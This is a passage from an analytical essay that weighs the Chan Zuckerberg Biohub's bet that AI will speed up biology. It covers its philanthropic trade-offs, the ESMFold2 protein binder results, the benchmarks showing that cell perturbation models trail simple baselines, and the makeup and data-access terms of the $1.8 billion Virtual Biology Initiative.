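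The slogan's goal of squeezing twenty years into six months is a fortyfold speedup, so the model would have to eliminate 97.5% of the time. Suppose a discovery takes ten years and a perfect model eliminates eight of them. The remaining two years of laboratory work limit the speedup to fivefold, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Laboratories could instead pursue many more discoveries at once, each at its old speed, but they would need the capacity to check them all. When Latent Space asked whether checking would become a bottleneck, Chan said she didn't know yet.

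Zuckerberg seems undecided about whether AI or biology will set the pace. He said that whether the goal takes 10, 20 or 40 years probably depends more on the pace of AI than on the pace of biology, but also that even the smartest model can't work out biology from first principles without data. If that data has to come from experiments, biology may well set the pace. Even after a discovery, a new drug still has to go through trials in people.

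### Does it follow that other giving should shrink?

If the founders are right that AI is about to make research far more productive, a dollar for science will buy more than it used to, while a dollar for a school or a housing group will buy the same as before. But they need a further premise to justify ending the other programs.

The couple's budget is far from fixed, so a dollar spent on housing need not be a dollar less for research. At $1 billion a year, they would need about 220 years to spend the Meta fortune behind CZI, while a private foundation of that size would have to pay out about $11 billion annually. CZI's total spending on The Primary School and California housing equals about four months of Biohub's budget. Zuckerberg may not want to sell Meta shares faster, but that choice doesn't show that science and schools compete for the same scarce money.

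Chan offered a different premise in June, writing that "trying to do everything makes it harder to deliver deep, lasting impact." On this view, attention is scarce. She told Latent Space that she envied people who run companies because they can see from financial results whether they are on track, while a donor can go for years without knowing. After trying many things, the couple concluded that, as a doctor and an engineer, they could add most where biology meets AI. Chan also wrote in the June letter that others might be better suited to lead in other areas, and that the couple's values had not changed.

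This sensible point about management applies fairly strongly to Biohub, which runs its own laboratories and so needs more of its founders' time than a grant program does. It also applies to a school that Chan founded and once chaired, but much less to a grant that pays another organisation's rent. CZI had already handed its criminal justice work to the Just Trust while continuing to fund it.

The founders would also need to compare the programs. Zuckerberg said at the launch that he felt the Biohub model was "the most impactful thing that we have done." He may be right, but neither letter compares what the science achieved per dollar with what the school or the housing grants achieved. Any such comparison would also require a judgement about how to weigh the particular poor children the school helped immediately against the unknown patients basic research helps later.

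The argument gives the couple a good reason to spend more on science and a fair one to stop running other projects themselves, but little reason to stop funding those projects.

### Reception

Zuckerberg told the launch audience that biologists find the goal of preventing and curing all diseases "wildly ambitious", while AI researchers ask why he is "so unambitious" as to allow decades for it. "And I do think the AI folks are gradually winning," he said. The audience was about 50 AI researchers and technology executives, so it leaned towards the AI researchers' view.

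Chan's account was kinder to the biologists. She told Latent Space that the timeline makes them uncomfortable, but that they can list the actual barriers when pressed, and that the AI researchers in turn learn where their data comes from. This seems the more useful way to treat the disagreement, because AI researchers have good reason to expect models to improve quickly and biologists know which experiments are slow.

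Part of the gap may come from the goal itself. In 2016 and still in June 2025, the couple wanted to cure, prevent or manage all disease. By November their slogan was "cure or prevent," but Zuckerberg told Latent Space that people would still fall ill and that doctors would catch problems early enough to keep everything "sort of manageable." A biologist who objects to the slogan might not object to this version of the goal.

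Jin Xin, deputy head of a life sciences institute in Shenzhen that belongs to the genomics group BGI, told 科技日报 in October 2026 that Biohub's approach could change how companies develop drugs. Jin said most AI drug research uses whatever data exists, whereas Biohub designs experiments around what its models need and uses their predictions to plan the next round. The newspaper cautioned that more data doesn't necessarily bring better predictions.

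In covering the launch, Axios noted that the couple had stopped funding the school, and Ortutay noted that they had ended grants for diversity and immigration. Ortutay also reported that CZI had removed from its website a statement about the exploitation of people of color in the name of research, a change that seems at odds with Chan's assurance about values.

Ortutay also noted that the couple were expanding their science funding just as the Trump administration cut billions from research and public health. Biohub can't replace that much money. Grens, in *Facebook CEO’s Donation a Boon to Basic Science*, noted that the couple's whole 2016 pledge was a tenth of what the NIH spent in a single year. Federal agencies have since joined Biohub's data effort, and Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) lists more than $500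 million over five years from the Department of Energy. The NIH is contributing datasets that the government had already paid for. The cuts also matter to Biohub because it makes tools for other scientists, and a laboratory that loses its federal grant has less use for them.

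## Evidence on whether AI can speed up biology as the founders expect

The founders' case depends on AI models predicting biology accurately enough to replace some experiments. In 2026 Biohub showed that its models can do this for one useful task, designing proteins that attach to a target. Predicting how whole cells behave matters more to the plan, and tests of this have so far been mostly discouraging.

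### Proteins

On 27 May 2026 Biohub (2026) released three linked tools from Alex Rives's team. ESMC is a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. ESMFold2 builds on ESMC to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein, or of several proteins bound together. The ESM Atlas is a searchable collection of 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Antibody drugs work this way, including some cancer drugs that block PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to hold off immune cells. To find a new binder, scientists usually have to make and test a great many candidates.

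Biohub's researchers did most of this search on a computer. They used ESMFold2 to screen tens of thousands of candidate designs in days, then made some of them in the laboratory. The designs were for five targets, all important in cancer or immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the minibinders (small, compact proteins) attached to their target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies. At the lowest of these rates, a laboratory that makes 20 designs can expect three to attach.

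Further tests also supported the designs. According to Biohub's *Binder Design with ESMFold2 Webinar*, electron microscopy showed one minibinder bound to its target as predicted, and an antibody fragment against PD-L1 restored signalling in immune cells. Tamarind Bio, which runs the model for customers, lists binding strengths from 70 nanomolar to 68 picomolar in *Use ESMFold2 Online*, with lower concentrations meaning tighter binding. Approved antibody drugs often fall in this range.

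This is good evidence for the modest version of the founders' argument, that a model can narrow the options scientists test. It doesn't show that drugs can now be developed in days, because ESMFold2 speeds up only the initial search. Biohub notes that a preclinical candidate, one not yet tested in people, typically takes three to four years to develop.

The atlas has much less laboratory evidence behind it. In a Nature article reprinted in Scientific American as *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Christine Orengo of University College London said scientists would first need to evaluate the predictions. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was weak on unusual proteins, especially those known only from DNA in soil, seawater and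 similar samples. Most of the atlas consists of such proteins. Its predictions are hardest to trust in the unknown parts of biology, where Rives thinks the atlas is most valuable.

Biohub is also one of several groups making fast progress. According to Tamarind Bio's summary of the results, ESMFold2 correctly predicted 53% of antibody-target pairs, compared with 47% for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, and 76% of other protein pairs, compared with 73%. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT called the predictions impressive but not very surprising, since DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs had made large gains earlier in the year with a private model. He expected ESMFold2 to be widely used because it is fully open source. Biohub described no safeguards against misuse when it announced the release.

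### How to test a virtual cell

A protein's sequence largely determines its shape. A cell's response to a drug also depends on what type of cell it is, what it was doing beforehand and what surrounds it. To find out whether a model can predict such responses, researchers run a perturbation test:

1. They take an experiment in which scientists switched many genes off or on, one or two at a time, and measured the activity of thousands of other genes.
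2. They hide the results of some of these interventions and train the model on the rest.
3. The model predicts the hidden results.
4. They compare its errors with those of a very simple rule, called a baseline.

One common baseline always predicts the average result across all the training interventions. It uses no information about which gene the scientists changed, so a model that can't beat it isn't much help in choosing between genes.

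Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep learning models in this way and published the results in Nature Methods in August 2025 as *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of the seven were foundation models, which their developers had first trained on large collections of cells.

In the first test, the data came from leukaemia cells in which scientists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

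predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

If gene A raises a third gene's activity by two units and gene B raises it by one, the rule predicts a rise of three. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule did.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict the cases in which their combined effect is larger or smaller than that sum, so a deep learning model might have been useful there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 possible ones, but no model was better at identifying them than a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

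The second test used single genes that had not been changed in the models' training data. None of the deep learning models consistently did better than predicting the average or using a simple linear model. The only method that consistently did better than both was a linear model first trained on perturbation data from a different type of cell. Training on atlases of unperturbed cells helped very little.

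The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes mistakes in running the models less likely. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer had already reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple baseline beat the leading deep learning models.

### The argument about scoring

Miller and colleagues (2025) replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that such results come largely from how researchers score the predictions. If an intervention changes 50 genes out of 10,000, a prediction of little or no change will score well when every gene counts equally, because it is nearly right about the other 9,950.

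Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that the proposed remedy gives more weight to genes that respond strongly. Researchers also add a "positive control", made by resampling real cells from the same experiment, to show how well a very good prediction could score. Deep learning models beat the average on these measures.

I think this objection is right about the scores, but it doesn't do enough to support the founders' expectations, because a model meant to replace experiments has to do more than beat an uninformative baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored predictions for the gene pairs on only the most strongly changed genes, and adding the single-gene effects was still more accurate than using the models.

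Other scores make every method look better than it is. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) showed that cells tend to change in some of the same ways whichever gene scientists alter, so a model can get a high correlation by predicting only the shared change. On ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established models. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concluded that the question was still open.

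### The 2026 benchmarks

Researchers have since used several scores side by side. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, three of them baselines, on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. On cells from new donors, all nine models' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the real changes. Yet their lists of the 50 genes that changed most matched only about 35% of the real list. For pairs of genes, the match was below 20%, even when both genes were in the training data.

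The drug predictions had a similar weakness. Two of the better models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes, but the response they predicted was less than a third of its real size. A scientist choosing a dose or comparing two drugs would need to know both the direction and the size of the response.

In September, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) reported the broadest of these tests, covering 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 measures. Predicted and real gene activity usually correlated above 0.95, but the match was closest where the intervention had done little. The method PerturbNet was best at finding the affected genes. No method consistently transferred what it had learned from one cell type to another, which a virtual cell would have to do.

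In October Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. These are some of their scores, with overlap meaning the share of the most affected genes that a method found:

| Method | Correlation with real changes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with known gene functions | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest with a foundation model's gene data | 0.52 | 7.1% |
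| Average of the training results | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| GEARS, a deep learning model | 0.45 | 6.3% |
| Large Perturbation Model, a deep learning model | 0.27 | 4.4% |

A random forest is an older technique that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The best random forest used Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what biologists already know about each gene. The second-best used what the foundation model scFoundation had learned about genes, so scFoundation's training had some value even though a simpler method made the final prediction.

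Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in a common scoring method. Many models give one prediction per intervention, which the software copies once for each real cell. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the copying makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger than a single prediction would justify. Even a baseline with no information about the interventions produced apparently significant changes in 69% of cases.

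These benchmarks mostly cover models from before 2026, and Panagopoulos and colleagues left newer ones such as State for later work. A harder test, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), is under way. Entrants must predict what happens when scientists turn down genes in six cell lines, using models that were not trained on perturbation data from those lines. They get only the cells' undisturbed state and a list of genes.

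Biohub has tested at least one of its own cell models on perturbations. *Reasoning with cells* describes rBio, a language model that learned partly from TranscriptFormer, Biohub's model of gene activity. rBio beat earlier systems on PerturbQA, a set of questions about perturbation experiments, and matched a version trained directly on experimental data. That is encouraging, but answering questions about genes is easier than predicting a cell's whole response. Neither rBio nor TranscriptFormer was among the models that Ahlmann-Eltze, Li or Panagopoulos and their colleagues compared with simple baselines. Biohub could run such a comparison itself, since *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks* lists perturbation prediction among the tasks in Biohub's testing kit.

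### Why Biohub wants more data

Biohub attributes the gap between proteins and cells to a lack of data. Evolution has in effect tested billions of protein sequences, and ESMC could learn from those that survived. No similar record exists of how cells respond to interventions. When Biohub (2026) launched the Virtual Biology Initiative in April, it said an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than anyone had.

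The benchmarks partly support this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that perturbation data improved predictions while atlas data barely did, so the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Mao and colleagues found that adding one dataset to the training improved all six of the measures they reported, but adding another from the same earlier study, on the same cell line, worsened all six. Adjusting the data to a common reference helped, which gives some support to Biohub's plan for shared standards.

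Rives expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate models within five years, according to *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, an October 2026 Reuters story on KSL. The benchmarks can't be used to check the five-year forecast, because nobody has trained a model on close to as much data as he has in mind.

### The $1.8 billion

On 7 October 2026 Biohub announced that the initiative had grown to $1.8 billion. The total combines quite different things:

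| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | The April pledge: $400 million for its own technology and data, $100 million for outside research |
| Department of Energy | Over $500 million | Measurement, modelling and computing over five years |
| National Institutes of Health | Over $500 million | Past federal spending on existing datasets |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New technologies and datasets |

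Excluding past federal spending, about $1.3 billion remains. Biohub had already announced its $500 million in April, so about $800 million in future spending was new in October.

Some of that may not be extra money either. The Department of Energy will use supercomputers, X-ray facilities and laboratories it already runs, and Biohub didn't say how much the department would have spent on them anyway. Biohub's own pledge is $100 million a year, a tenth of the operating budget it announced in 2025, and could be part of that budget. The new money is therefore between $300 million and $1.3 billion. Part of the $300 million comes from Meta, which Zuckerberg runs.

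The existing datasets may still be useful. Biohub will standardise them for training AI models, and old data in a usable form can save scientists from repeating experiments. But they don't close the gap that Rives describes, since the world already has them.

### Open data, after a year

In April Biohub promised to make the data it generates "open and freely available". In October Rives told Axios that commercial funders would first get a year of exclusive access (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). He said the project had to offer "some incentive for commercial players". Government-funded work will not have this restriction.

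The April promise set no release date, so the delay doesn't strictly break it, but it does weaken it. If the first commercially funded dataset is ready in October 2027, outside scientists might not see it until October 2028, two years into a five-year effort, while some of the world's richest AI companies could already be training on it. Chan told Reuters that Biohub had always treated its work as "a community asset, not just for one group", but that wouldn't be true of the data the companies pay for during its first year.

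The arrangement is still better for other scientists than if companies collected the same data and never released it. How much it disadvantages them depends on how much of the data it covers, and Biohub plans to approach drug companies next.

### After the prediction

Faster prediction gives scientists more ideas to test, but they still have to test them in a laboratory. Between 71% and 85% of the antibody-derived designs from ESMFold2 failed to attach to their targets, and Biohub's researchers had to make and test the proteins to learn which ones worked. Panagopoulos and colleagues similarly warn that a cell model's good benchmark score isn't evidence that a treatment works, and that any biological use of the model's predictions needs separate experiments.

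Automation may relieve some of the pressure. According to 科技日报, the life sciences company Danaher plans to open an AI-driven laboratory in early 2027 that will design, make and test antibodies. Danaher hopes to find binding molecules up to eight times as fast as with traditional methods, but has not yet done so. The Department of Energy is also contributing automated laboratories to Biohub's initiative.

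Clinical trials are harder to speed up. Doctors have to wait to see whether patients improve or have side effects, which can take years for a slow disease. A model could help more by preventing failures. Most drugs that enter trials fail, often because blocking the chosen target doesn't help patients as much as scientists hoped. If companies chose better targets, they would need fewer trials for each successful drug, even if each trial took just as long.

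Researchers have to choose the targets for ESMFold2, and Biohub's picked five proteins that biologists already knew were important. Companies sell drugs against several of them. To find new targets, scientists need to know how blocking a particular protein will affect a diseased cell, and current cell models are poor at this kind of prediction.
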